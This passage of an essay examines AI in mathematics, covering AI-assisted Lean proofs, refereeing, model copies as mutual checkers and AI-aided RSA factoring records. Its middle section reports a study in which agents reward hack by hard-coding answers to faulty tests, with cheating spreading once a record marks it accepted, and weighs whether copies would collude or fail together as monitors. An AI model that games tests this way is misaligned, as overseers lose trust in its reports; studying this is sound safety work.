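On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. Alpöge had guessed that most of his version was unnecessary, and he was evidently right. Four days later the company Axiom extended the method to a wider family of number systems in *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026). People can therefore build on a proof, with AI's help, before anyone can fully explain why it works.

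Axiom's extension still depends on trust in referees. It uses three published results without proving them again, and Lean has checked only that the new theorems follow from them. If referees missed an error in one of those results, the new theorems could be false even if the Lean code is perfect.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

On October 6, six weeks before the Riemann proof, OpenAI put 722 mathematics papers on GitHub, a website for sharing code. An internal general-purpose model had produced them. The most important paper concerned a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* reports that Terence Tao called it the biggest advance on the subject in 50 years and predicted that people and AI together might settle the full hypothesis by 2050.

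Published counts of the release differ because some count papers and others count separate results. The model produced 722 papers. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, counts 372 separate results in 719 files. The three missing files are presumably the three papers that OpenAI withdrew because of a sign error, none of which had come with Lean code.

The share that Lean has checked is harder to determine. Buzzard writes on Xena that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, which would be about 325 papers. In a passage of the same post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code, which would be 40% of the papers if each theorem had its own paper. The code for about 38 of the 290, however, does not state the paper's main theorem. That leaves roughly 250 with the main theorem stated in Lean, or about 35% of the papers on the same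 assumption.

Paper 194 is a good example of the gap. It announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is not the conjecture but Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard considers impressive. OpenAI never said the code proved the conjecture, but a hurried reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper could easily have thought so. No proof checker would have corrected the mistake, because the code is valid, so somebody has to compare the English statement with the formal one.

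OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service. The 372 results would then have taken about 1,100 hours, which a few hundred copies could complete in an afternoon. A referee who spent a working week on each of the 719 remaining papers would need about 14 years.

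These figures don't show how reliably the model solves open problems, because that depends on how many problems OpenAI tried. 372 successes in 500 attempts would show much greater reliability than 372 in 50,000. OpenAI says the repository includes statistics on attempted problems, along with ten summaries of the model's reasoning. It is also unclear whether the three-hour average includes the failures.

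### Why rejection lost its force

Sophie Huiberts, a mathematician who studies optimisation, thinks the papers would all be "easy rejects". In her view, anyone who proves a theorem owes other mathematicians an explanation of what they did, including which steps are new. She objects that OpenAI's papers give poor credit for ideas, split results into too many pieces and are very hard to follow. She adds that some OpenAI customers had already found some of the results with ChatGPT and were writing them up properly.

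Her account of the duty is convincing, but referees enforced it by threatening to reject papers, and that threat does not work on OpenAI. A young mathematician who can't publish may not find a job, and so will rewrite a bad paper repeatedly if the editor insists. OpenAI's model has no career that depends on publishing, and the company can put its papers online whenever it likes. The remaining pressure is reputation, which had some effect. Before the release, OpenAI consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent body at the Institute for Advanced Study.

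The group had published general recommendations on September 29. OpenAI says it drew on these and on the group's private advice, and it set up rules for citing and revising the papers. It also says it is still looking for a home for the papers that is run by mathematicians and meets the group's guidelines, and that future papers will have better citations and clearer explanations. But the group could only advise, and OpenAI published first and promised to improve. An editor could have refused to publish until the explanations were better.

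Lean experts worried instead that others would respond by formalizing mathematics indiscriminately. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome a large, coordinated effort but warn that a careless one would probably do lasting damage.

Credit may be the hardest thing to replace. Quanta Magazine quotes David Holmes, a mathematician at Leiden, who points out that an author used to be the person who had the idea, wrote the text, answered questions about it and would be embarrassed by a mistake. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which says that credit and responsibility should stay with people. OpenAI nevertheless signs its papers with the company's name, and Anthropic has listed Claude as an author. Hexagon, a new website for unrefereed papers, requires a person to take responsibility for each one and to disclose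 how much of it they understand.

The Clay Mathematics Institute also offers a million-dollar prize for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) noted on November 25 that the institute had not yet recognised the proof. The institute's rules have long required publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, so several computer checks in one day are not enough to win the prize.

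Conferences have had to act faster because they have deadlines. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027. Its programme committee said AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may both use AI, but authors may submit at most five papers, and each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, so a careless paper can embarrass its authors even if the committee rejects it.

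The rules tie the number of papers to the number of human authors, which copying AI agents does not increase. Ten thousand agents can write papers all week, but each paper needs a person to put their name to it and explain it on camera, and each person can do this no more than five times. The committee has in effect stopped treating a finished proof as evidence that somebody understands it. A determined author could still learn a script for the video, but would risk embarrassment if caught.

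### What people still do with a checked proof

The generalised Riemann hypothesis has consequences for computing, and one of them shows how little a proof can change by itself. In 1976 Gary Miller found a fast test for whether a number n is prime, but it was guaranteed to be correct only if the generalised hypothesis was true. Eric Bach's later version tries every base (a smaller number used to test n) up to 2(ln n)². This test has been guaranteed correct since November, but it requires about four million bases for a 2,048-bit number. Ordinary software tries at most a few dozen random bases, and its chance of error is already negligible. The people who maintain such software have no reason to change it, and it would change only if they decided to change it.

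Alpöge's archive looks more like something a strict mathematics-only AI might produce than anything else released that autumn. It is a formal proof of a statement that people supplied, with almost no explanation. This suggests that people would be sure of such a proof within a day and then spend weeks trying to find out why the statement was true. The archive is not evidence that a strict system could have found the proof, because Claude had learned number theory from human writing, the archive uses a long list of published results, and Alpöge chose the approach. A strict system also could not have helped write Rubinstein's guide, because it would know no English.

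Checking by computer also carries a risk that refereeing did not, because Lean files can contain programs that run while Lean compiles them. The dozens of people who compiled Alpöge's archive ran 17 million lines of AI-written code on their own machines before anyone had read them. Nobody has reported anything malicious. The final checks used an exported copy of the proof that cannot run code, but somebody had to compile the archive to make that copy.

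A strict mathematics-only AI would not know that those machines exist, but a general-purpose model does. A famous theorem also gives people a strong reason to run its files quickly. Lean's new checking command runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, unless the user turns this off. Rubinstein checked the shortened proof without the sandbox that the comparison tool normally uses, because the university's cluster did not allow it.

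## Cheating among AI agents: whether copies can check one another as colleagues do

Lean can replace the referee who checks whether a proof is correct. But colleagues also notice when somebody breaks the rules, and they can refuse to go along. Anyone who wants to use mathematics for a war or a fraud usually needs help from several people, who have different values and can each say no. Copies of one model have the same training, so it isn't obvious that any of them would object to something the others accept.

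### Grothendieck's resignation

In the 1960s Alexander Grothendieck rebuilt algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by equations. He worked at the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques (IHES), a small research institute outside Paris. In *How I Became a Militant*, Grothendieck (1970) recalls learning by chance in November 1969 that the institute had been taking money from the military for three years. The money came with no conditions on anyone's research. Jackson's biographical article *Comme Appelé du Néant* reports that it never exceeded about 5% of the budget.

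Grothendieck wanted the institute to stop taking military money. By his account, two of his four fellow professors favoured keeping the money, one was indifferent and one was hesitant, but all four would rather have lost the money than lost him. The director, Léon Motchane, agreed to stop. A few months later the budget was tight, and Motchane accepted a grant from the army minister. Grothendieck tried to persuade the other professors to resign with him, including Pierre Deligne, who had joined less than a year earlier largely on his recommendation. None did, and he resigned in May 1970. He believed that wholehearted support from his colleagues would have been enough to win.

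The resignation mainly stopped Grothendieck's own research. Jackson (1999), in *The IHÉS at Forty*, writes that his mathematical career mostly ended when he left the IHÉS. He persuaded few other mathematicians. Almost 3,000 people attended the international congress in Nice that September, and he recruited four of them to Survivre, his new group opposing militarism and environmental destruction, according to *Chapter 5. After resigning from the IHES, 1970*, from a biography of Grothendieck. When he challenged the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin over a lecture on how one aircraft can pursue another, Pontryagin answered that all mathematics could have military uses, so mathematicians could not concern themselves with applications.

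Grothendieck also could not take back the work he had already published. Deligne used it to finish proving the Weil conjectures, and Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relies on it. According to the American Mathematical Society, the Chinese technology company Huawei has recruited the mathematician Laurent Lafforgue to apply Grothendieck's toposes, a very general notion of space.

One of Grothendieck's refusals did work. The physicist Louis Michel recalled showing him a poster for a conference where he was the main speaker, and asking whether he knew what NATO, the sponsor, was. He didn't. After Michel explained, Grothendieck wrote to the organisers, who turned down NATO's support and kept him as a speaker, because they wanted him and could not invite a second Grothendieck.

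Suppose all five professors at the institute had been copies of Grothendieck. They would have resigned together, and Motchane would probably have given in, since he would have had no professors left. If they had all been copies of a colleague who favoured the money, nobody would have objected. Either all the copies refuse or none do. A model that reliably refused to help with something could therefore restrain its owner more than any group of people could, because the owner could not find one willing copy among thousands. But the owner has options Motchane lacked, such as deleting the conversation in which a copy refused, rewording the request, or retraining the model.

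### What agents did after seeing a cheat

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested what AI agents do when one of them breaks a rule. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments on five OpenAI models and one Anthropic model, fixing the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. The first 14 experiments used only copies of GPT-5.6 Luna.

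All the tasks were programming problems, and none asked for a mathematical proof. Each problem came with tests, one of which was wrong. For example, an agent might have to write a program that adds up a list of numbers, and one test expects 2 + 3 + 4 to equal 10. A correct program fails that test. An honest agent could submit it anyway, or stop and report the faulty test. A cheating agent could add a line that returns 10 whenever the list is 2, 3, 4, which the instructions explicitly forbade.

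When the agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of the code each teammate submitted. Software marked code as accepted if it passed the tests, including the faulty one. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, 33% of agents cheated even though the record was still empty and they had seen no one else do it. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents got that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty record and no such sentence, so being in a team did not by itself make the agents cheat.

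Vaid offers two explanations for why cheating spread. One is that agents treated acceptance as permission. They often cited it in their written reasoning, as in "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. The other explanation is that agents found a method in the record that worked, when every honest solution failed. This would explain why so many still copied a cheat despite the line about the audit. Both explanations are probably right.

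In another experiment, the reviewer was a copy of GPT-5.6 Luna, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 workers who then saw the cheat, nearly always marked as rejected, cheated too. The copies could easily recognise a cheat when asked to look for one, but many still cheated when their job was to pass the tests. This is encouraging for using copies as reviewers, but catching a cheat is not enough to prevent more cheating if other agents can still read it.

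Honest agents could restrain the others if they spoke up early enough. When an agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of its teammates cheated if the cheat had no label in the record, but 82% did if the record already marked it as accepted. A second warning reduced cheating further. In teams where one member had cheated and the record had no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

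Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours, without labels. Vaid set up one agent in each network to cheat in every round and 64 others to stay honest. When the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of the remaining agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some of that gap may arise because a test that is easy to cheat on tends to produce both cheating agents and cheating neighbours.

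It is less clear how long the habit lasts. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. In the large networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

The results also depend heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat. This isn't simply a difference between companies, since Vaid mentions another group's finding that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Cheating spread among all the OpenAI models, so agents do not have to be identical to copy one another's cheats. But if a model reliably refuses to cheat, running more copies of it does not introduce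 cheating.

### How many opinions 10,000 copies are worth

Even honest copies may make the same mistakes. Statisticians have a formula for how much this matters. Suppose that N checkers each make errors with variance σ², and that the errors of any two checkers have correlation r. The variance of their average error is then

σ²(1 + (N − 1)r)/N.

If the checkers were independent, N_eff of them would have an average error with variance σ²/N_eff. Setting the two equal gives

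N_eff = N/(1 + (N − 1)r).

When r is 0, N checkers are worth N independent ones, and when r is 1, they are worth only one. With r = 0.1, 10,000 checkers are worth 10,000/1,000.9, or about 10 independent ones. Adding more checkers can never raise the total above 1/r. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the same figure, about ten, for a committee of a thousand.

Researchers have measured r for language models, and it is usually well above 0.1. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same ability would almost never all have been wrong. Kohli estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent, but this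 comparison favors people because the study treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so any mistake that most of them made was counted as correct.

Copies of a single model do worse. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 small models to estimate quantities that nobody could look up exactly. Two answers from the same model had errors with a correlation of 0.906, so thirty copies were equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers. When the agents debated for three rounds, the spread of answers within a team fell by 93%, but the error they shared hardly changed. A person reading the debate might have trusted the answers more because the agents reached a consensus, without good reason.

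Two other studies measured models that grade or label text. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check product labels for online shops, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had ten models judge which of two answers was better. The last column of the table gives the formula's result for 10,000 checkers with the same correlation.

| Checkers | Study | Error correlation | What 10,000 would be worth |
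|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one small model | Fortuna and Bertalanič | 0.906 | 1.1 |
| Different small models | Fortuna and Bertalanič | 0.591 | 1.7 |
| Judges from the same model family | *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| Nine models from seven companies | Kohli | 0.391 | 2.6 |
| Judges from different model families | *SynthAVE* | 0.34 | 2.9 |
| Ten open-weight judges | *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 0.206 | 4.9 |

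Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had been guessing. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

None of these studies asked models to check proofs, and there is good reason to expect proofs to be different. The formula is about averages and votes, but a mathematician who finds a gap in a proof can show it to the others and does not need to outvote them. An agent in the Fermat project caught a false lemma this way after another copy had approved it.

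Extra copies therefore help as long as at least one of them can find the mistake. Suppose that a model cannot detect 10% of flaws, and that each copy has an even chance of spotting any other flaw. A single copy misses 55% of flaws, ten copies together miss about 10.1%, and ten thousand still miss 10%. After ten copies have checked, almost all the remaining flaws are ones that the model cannot detect.

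### Proofs and plans

Lean can catch the flaws that every copy misses, because it does not rely on what the model has learned. Lean's kernel may have bugs, but these come from mistakes in its own code, so a false step that fools 10,000 copies is no more likely than any other false step to get past it. This is less true if the agents search for bugs in Lean, so it helps to run several proof checkers, as volunteers did with the Riemann proof.

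Lean is also harder to cheat than the tests in Vaid's experiments. A program can pass a test by giving special answers for the few inputs the test uses, but a proof of a theorem about all whole numbers has to cover every one of them. An agent under pressure to succeed could still replace the theorem with an easier one, so somebody has to check that it hasn't.

There is no equivalent of Lean for checking plans. Nobody could have formalized the question of whether the IHES should take the army's money and had a computer settle it, because the answer depended on facts about the army and on what the professors valued. The same is true of whether a company should release a model or a bank should trust a new trading system. If copies of one model draw up such a plan and other copies review it, the reviewers may miss whatever the planners missed. A reviewer model from a different company helps,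 but by the *SynthAVE* figures, even a huge panel drawn from different families would be equivalent to only about three independent judges, compared with two for a panel from one family.

Copies might also cooperate on a bad plan more easily than people would. People who want to do something wrong have to worry that one of them will refuse or tell somebody, and copies with the same values may not pose that risk to one another. Vaid's results only partly support this worry. Each agent saw a cheat and used the same idea in its own code, without conspiring with the others. The agents also had no chance to report a teammate to a person outside the team. There is much stronger evidence that copies fail together than that they would plot together, but an owner who relies on copies to watch one another should worry about both.

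Vaid recommends that a system mark code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and that the team receive warnings from honest agents before the code is accepted. Both measures take little effort, and neither requires the agents to have different values. But hidden tests only work where somebody knows what the right answer looks like, and for a plan that is often in dispute.

### Whether a mathematics-only AI would care what its copies do

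Vaid's agents were general-purpose language models, which had learned from human writing what a teammate is and what it means for a group to accept something. A strict mathematics-only AI would have no data about either. If its copies shared a library of lemmas, each copy would receive only mathematical statements and proofs, with nothing to show that another copy had written them, so it would have no reason to protect, imitate or report the other copies. A loose version trained on research papers would have at least some data about co-authors and referees.

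A bad idea could still spread through the strict system. When some of Vaid's single agents saw the code for a working cheat, with no author named, the number that cheated rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Telling them that the code came from an accepted teammate made no difference.

In mathematics the effect could be far more extreme. Suppose one copy came across a bug in Lean that let it prove 0 = 1, and this result went into the shared library as a lemma. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so any other copy that used the lemma could prove whatever it was working on in a line or two. If the copies were still in training, they would all get rewards for doing this. No copy would need to know that the others existed. The remedy, much like Vaid's, is to keep a lemma out of the library until a second, independent checker has accepted it.

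The strict system would also have no way to object to how people used its theorems. Grothendieck did not know what NATO was, but he acted once a colleague told him. Nobody could explain NATO to the strict system, because it has no data about armies or alliances and no language for discussing them. It would not resign, so any refusal would have to come from the people who apply its theorems.

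## Codebreaking: Bletchley Park and the RSA factoring records of 2026

Many people have to help apply most theorems before they change anything outside mathematics. Codebreaking requires less of this help than almost anything else. A government can read its enemy's messages without the enemy's consent, and perhaps without its knowledge. So if mathematical ability leads directly to worldly power anywhere, it should do so in codebreaking.

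The best-known human case is Bletchley Park, the country house north of London where Britain broke German codes in the Second World War. The AI case comes from September 2026, when coding agents helped two engineers break the record for factoring large numbers. The difficulty of factoring protects RSA, a code that much of the internet still uses.

### How Rejewski shrank the problem

The German army enciphered its radio messages with Enigma, a machine that looked like a typewriter. Each key press sent a current through a plugboard, where cables swapped pairs of letters, and then through three wired rotors. The current then lit up a different letter. At least one rotor turned with every press, so the same letter could come out differently each time. Anyone with an identical machine and that day's settings could read the message.

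Marian Rejewski, a 27-year-old mathematician at the Polish Cipher Bureau, worked out the wiring of the German army's Enigma rotors in December 1932 without having seen one. He treated each part of the machine as a permutation (a rearrangement of the alphabet) and solved equations for the unknown ones. He also had documents that a German official had sold to French intelligence, including two months of settings, and he later called this material decisive.

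Rejewski still had to find the settings for each new day. With six cables, there were about 100 billion ways to connect the plugboard and 105,456 ways to order and position the rotors, or about 10¹⁶ combinations. But operators began each message by enciphering a three-letter key twice, so the first and fourth letters of every message stood for the same letter. With enough messages from one day, he could follow chains from first letters to fourth letters. If A led to F, F to K and K back to A, those letters formed a cycle of three. The plugboard affects which letters are in each cycle but, by a theorem about permutations, not the cycles' lengths. He could therefore ignore the plugboard until he had the rotor settings, which made the search 100 billion times smaller.

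The remaining work was clerical. Rejewski and two colleagues spent more than a year compiling a card index of the cycle lengths for all 105,456 rotor settings. With the index, they could look up the day's settings in 10 to 20 minutes.

In December 1938 the Germans began choosing their three rotors from a set of five, which raised the number of possible orders from 6 to 60. The Poles worked out the wiring of the new rotors, but they now needed ten times as many search machines as they had and could not pay for them. In July 1939, five weeks before Germany invaded, they gave their methods to the British and the French.

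### Twenty clerks and twenty typists

Britain could pay for more machines. At Bletchley, Alan Turing designed one called the bombe, which relied on a crib, a phrase the codebreakers expected to find in a message, such as the standard opening of a weather report. This meant it did not need the repeated key that the Germans were about to abandon. Enigma never turned a letter into itself, so a clerk could slide a 20-letter crib along the message and rule out about 54% of the wrong places at a glance. The bombe then tried one rotor position after another and rejected any that implied a contradiction, such as a cable joining A to both K and M.

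Gordon Welchman, another Cambridge mathematician, noticed that a cable joining A to K also joins K to A. He designed a panel of wires that let the bombe use this fact to reject far more wrong positions. A bombe took about 20 minutes to try every position for one rotor order. One machine would have needed 20 hours to try all 60 orders, and the Germans changed the settings every day. Britain had about 200 bombes by the end of the war.

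Welchman's other big contribution was to organise the work like a factory. Radio operators at interception stations wrote down the messages, one hut at Bletchley found the settings, and another translated the decrypted messages and passed them to commanders.

Bletchley Park was soon short of staff. On October 21, 1941, Turing, Welchman and two colleagues bypassed their superiors and wrote to Winston Churchill, the prime minister. Their requests were small. About twenty untrained clerks would allow a punched-card section to work at night again, which would save at least twelve hours a day in finding the naval settings. About twenty typists would be enough to decode messages from the Middle East that had been going unread since May. The next day, Churchill ordered that they be given all they wanted. By early 1945, nearly 9,000 people worked at Bletchley and its outstations, not counting the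 thousands at the interception stations.

A shortage of people to type and file limited the work at Bletchley Park. Copies of a general-purpose AI model could have removed that limit by doing the typing and filing, and Turing would only have needed to write to ask for money for computers.

Copies of Turing would have helped much less after February 1942, when German submarines in the Atlantic added a fourth rotor to their Enigma machines. This multiplied the positions to search by 26, and over the next ten months Bletchley solved only three days' settings. The blackout ended because sailors from HMS *Petard*, two of whom drowned, took codebooks from a sinking submarine. The codebreakers got new cribs from these books, whose contents even a thousand copies of Turing could not have deduced.

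Bletchley's codebreakers gave power to other people. Commanders decided how to use the messages, sometimes badly. General Bernard Freyberg had much of the German plan for invading Crete in May 1941 but still lost the island. Turing lost his security clearance after his conviction for homosexuality in 1952, and Welchman lost his American clearance after publishing a book about Bletchley in 1982. Codebreakers usually work for a state, as James Simons did before he founded the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies. The state owns both the messages and the means of acting on them.

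### A code with nothing to steal except two primes

After the war, Bletchley's organisation became GCHQ, a British intelligence agency. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician there, invented a code that lets strangers send each other secrets without first agreeing on a key. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman independently invented the same code in 1977, and it is called RSA after their initials.

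To receive messages in RSA, a person picks two prime numbers, say 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with a second number, here 3. Someone who wants to send the number 4 works out

4³ = 64 = 33 + 31

and sends the remainder, 31. To read it, the recipient uses a private number d, chosen so that 3d leaves a remainder of 1 on division by (3 − 1)(11 − 1) = 20. Here d = 7, because 3 × 7 = 21. The recipient then works out

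31⁷ = 27,512,614,111 = 33 × 833,715,579 + 4

and gets the 4 back.

Everything except the two primes and the 7 is public. An eavesdropper who can factor 33 into 3 × 11 can calculate 20 and then 7, and read every message. Factoring 33 is easy, but real keys are usually at least 2,048 bits long, or about 617 decimal digits.

Breaking RSA is a much more purely mathematical problem than breaking Enigma. Bletchley needed stolen books, stock phrases and a feel for how German operators behaved. An RSA key is a whole number that its owner publishes, and breaking it means finding two numbers that multiply to give it.

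### Two records in sixteen days

In 1991 the company founded by RSA's inventors published a list of numbers and challenged people to factor them. In 2020 RSA-250, which has 829 bits, became the largest number on the list that anyone had publicly factored. According to *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), the calculation took about 2,700 years of processor time, spread over tens of thousands of machines. Nadia Heninger, one of the team, explains in UC San Diego's *New record set for cryptographic challenge* that people need such records to decide how long keys should be.

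On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, which has 862 bits. On September 19, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives both factors and credits Claude. Lu factored another number in November, but it was one bit shorter than Weis's, according to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), an anonymous website that tracks these records.

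Anyone can confirm the results by multiplying the factors together, without a referee or Lean. It was less clear how Lu had found them. He joked about "good old paper and pencil", and Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reported that he had seemingly used no AI and had presumably tried primes at random. But random guessing could not have worked, because there are about 3 × 10¹²⁷ primes with 130 digits, far too many for any realistic number of computers to search.

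Lu had used the number field sieve, the fastest published method for ordinary computers and numbers of this size. It builds on an old trick. To factor 1,909, for example, one looks for squares that exceed it by a number with only small prime factors:

44² = 1,909 + 27

47² = 1,909 + 300

The remainders 27 and 300 are not squares, but their product is 8,100, which is 90². So (44 × 47)² and 90² leave the same remainder when divided by 1,909, which means 1,909 divides their difference, (44 × 47 − 90) × (44 × 47 + 90). The first factor is 1,978. The largest number that divides both 1,978 and 1,909 is 23, and 1,909 = 23 × 83.

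The number field sieve finds such equations, called relations, in a more elaborate way, and a 260-digit number requires billions of them. A computer then has to pick out a set whose product is a square. *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* is kjfriedo's summary, for a Czech news site, of Lu's technical report. The search produced 13.85 billion relations, 8.3 billion of them distinct, and choosing among them meant solving a matrix with about 656 million rows. The job used about 4,900 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics chip running for one day), which Lu priced at about $414,000, and the main calculation took two weeks.

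The search for relations took about 3,800 of those GPU-days. Machines can search different ranges without communicating, much as the bombes could try different rotor orders. The matrix took only 467 GPU-days, but it is harder to divide because the machines have to keep exchanging results.

GPUs ran an ordinary factoring program, and the AI agents did none of the factoring themselves. Lu's agents, which were copies of Cognition's Devin, helped to write and speed up the GPU code, tune the settings and organise the runs. Weis used Claude in a similar way, for a job that *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) puts at about 30 GPU-years over ten days.

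People supplied most of what the agents worked with. Mathematicians had developed the sieve by the early 1990s, and researchers had written CADO-NFS, the free software that Lu's agents moved to GPUs. Lu and Weis chose the targets and had many GPUs available. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Weis's were otherwise idle. Lu stresses that his result contains no new mathematics. He estimates that better engineering cut the cost of the search to about a tenth of the lowest publicly known before.

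### What another thousand bits would cost

The work that the number field sieve needs to factor n grows roughly like

L(n) = exp(1.923 (ln n)^(1/3) (ln ln n)^(2/3)).

For 896 bits, ln n is about 621 and ln ln n is about 6.43, so the exponent is about 56.7. It is about 60.1 for 1,024 bits and about 81.0 for 2,048 bits. Going from 896 to 1,024 bits therefore multiplies the work by e^3.4, or about 30, and going from 1,024 to 2,048 bits multiplies it by e^20.9, or about 1.2 billion.

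The formula leaves out smaller terms, memory and the difficulty of solving a huge matrix, but it agrees fairly well with recent experience. It predicts that RSA-260 would take 2.6 times as much work as RSA-250, and Emmanuel Thomé, one of the people who factored RSA-250, told Scientific American to expect roughly three times. It also predicts a factor of 2.6 between the two September records, and the GPU time rose by a factor of about 2.2.

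The table starts from Weis's 30 GPU-years and assumes Lu's price, which works out at about $84 per GPU-day.

| Key length | Work compared with 896 bits | GPU-years | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 896 bits | 1 | 30 | $0.9 million |
| 1,024 bits | 30 | 900 | $28 million |
| 1,536 bits | 3 million | 90 million | $2.8 trillion |
| 2,048 bits | 35 billion | 1 trillion | $32,000 trillion |

A government or a large AI company could afford the computation in the second row. 100,000 GPUs could do 900 GPU-years of work in about three days, not counting the matrix step. So copying the program onto more machines puts 1,024-bit keys at risk, and some old equipment still uses them.

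The last row is out of reach with this method. Ten million GPUs would need about 100,000 years, at a cost of more than two centuries of the whole world's economic output. Better engineering would not close the gap. A tenfold saving like Lu's adds about 80 bits around the current record, and getting from 1,024 to 2,048 bits would take nine successive tenfold savings.

A human team and ten thousand AI agents would face the same curve, because it comes from the problem, or at least from the best published way of solving it. Most of the limits discussed so far, such as having one body or needing a job, come from being human, and escaping them doesn't change the curve.

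### Whether a better algorithm exists

Rejewski's theorem made his problem 100 billion times smaller, and nobody has proved that a new theorem couldn't do the same for factoring. Recht (2026), in *Your Bank Account Remains Secure*, writes that factoring "has no right being so hard". He explains that the security of public-key encryption does not rest on the P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem with easily checked answers also has an efficient solution. Even a proof that some of these problems have no efficient solution would not show that factoring is one of them. In 1994 Peter Shor found a fast factoring method for quantum computers, but the largest number that *Is RSA broken?* lists as factored this way on real hardware is 21.

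Finding a faster algorithm is mathematical research, and AI models have become good at that. In the summer of 2026, a version of Claude called Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in a weakened test version of HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. TweakTown's *Claude AI cracks post-quantum security test in under four hours* reports that this made it possible to recover the whole key in 3 hours 42 minutes on one server. Claude also devised a theoretical attack on a version of AES-128, a very common cipher, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten. The attack was 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones. Neither result threatens systems in use. According to *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), a post on Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens and told the model that the company was "not looking for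 low hanging fruit".

An attack that scales better than earlier ones may still be useless in practice. In November Anthropic gave cryptographers a quantum attack on a family of problems called module lattices, which underlie several of the newest US encryption standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a review group of cryptographers, found that the computation the attack needs grows far more slowly with the size of the lattice than anyone had expected. But at the sizes people use, even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps on a quantum computer would not be nearly enough, and older attacks need much less computation. The group expects improvements, and advises people to adopt the new standards anyway, at the highest security level they can manage.

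Some newer findings look more serious. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and have not published the methods or named the affected systems. They say that the public faces no immediate threat and that the new post-quantum standards are unaffected.

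Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had advised operators of national security systems to move faster to those standards. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing: "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography ..." *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that researchers expect the attacks to improve.

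This does not necessarily mean that anyone can factor a 2,048-bit number. EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026) reports that in late November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had rejected rumours that an AI company had a practical fast method for factoring, although he thought the companies might have other undisclosed results. There are also ways to attack RSA without factoring. Ferreira's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* (2026) describes an attack on a stripped-down form of the code, though it is not yet very practical. But if the secret findings do include a faster way to factor, the table's last row is wrong for the few people who know that method.

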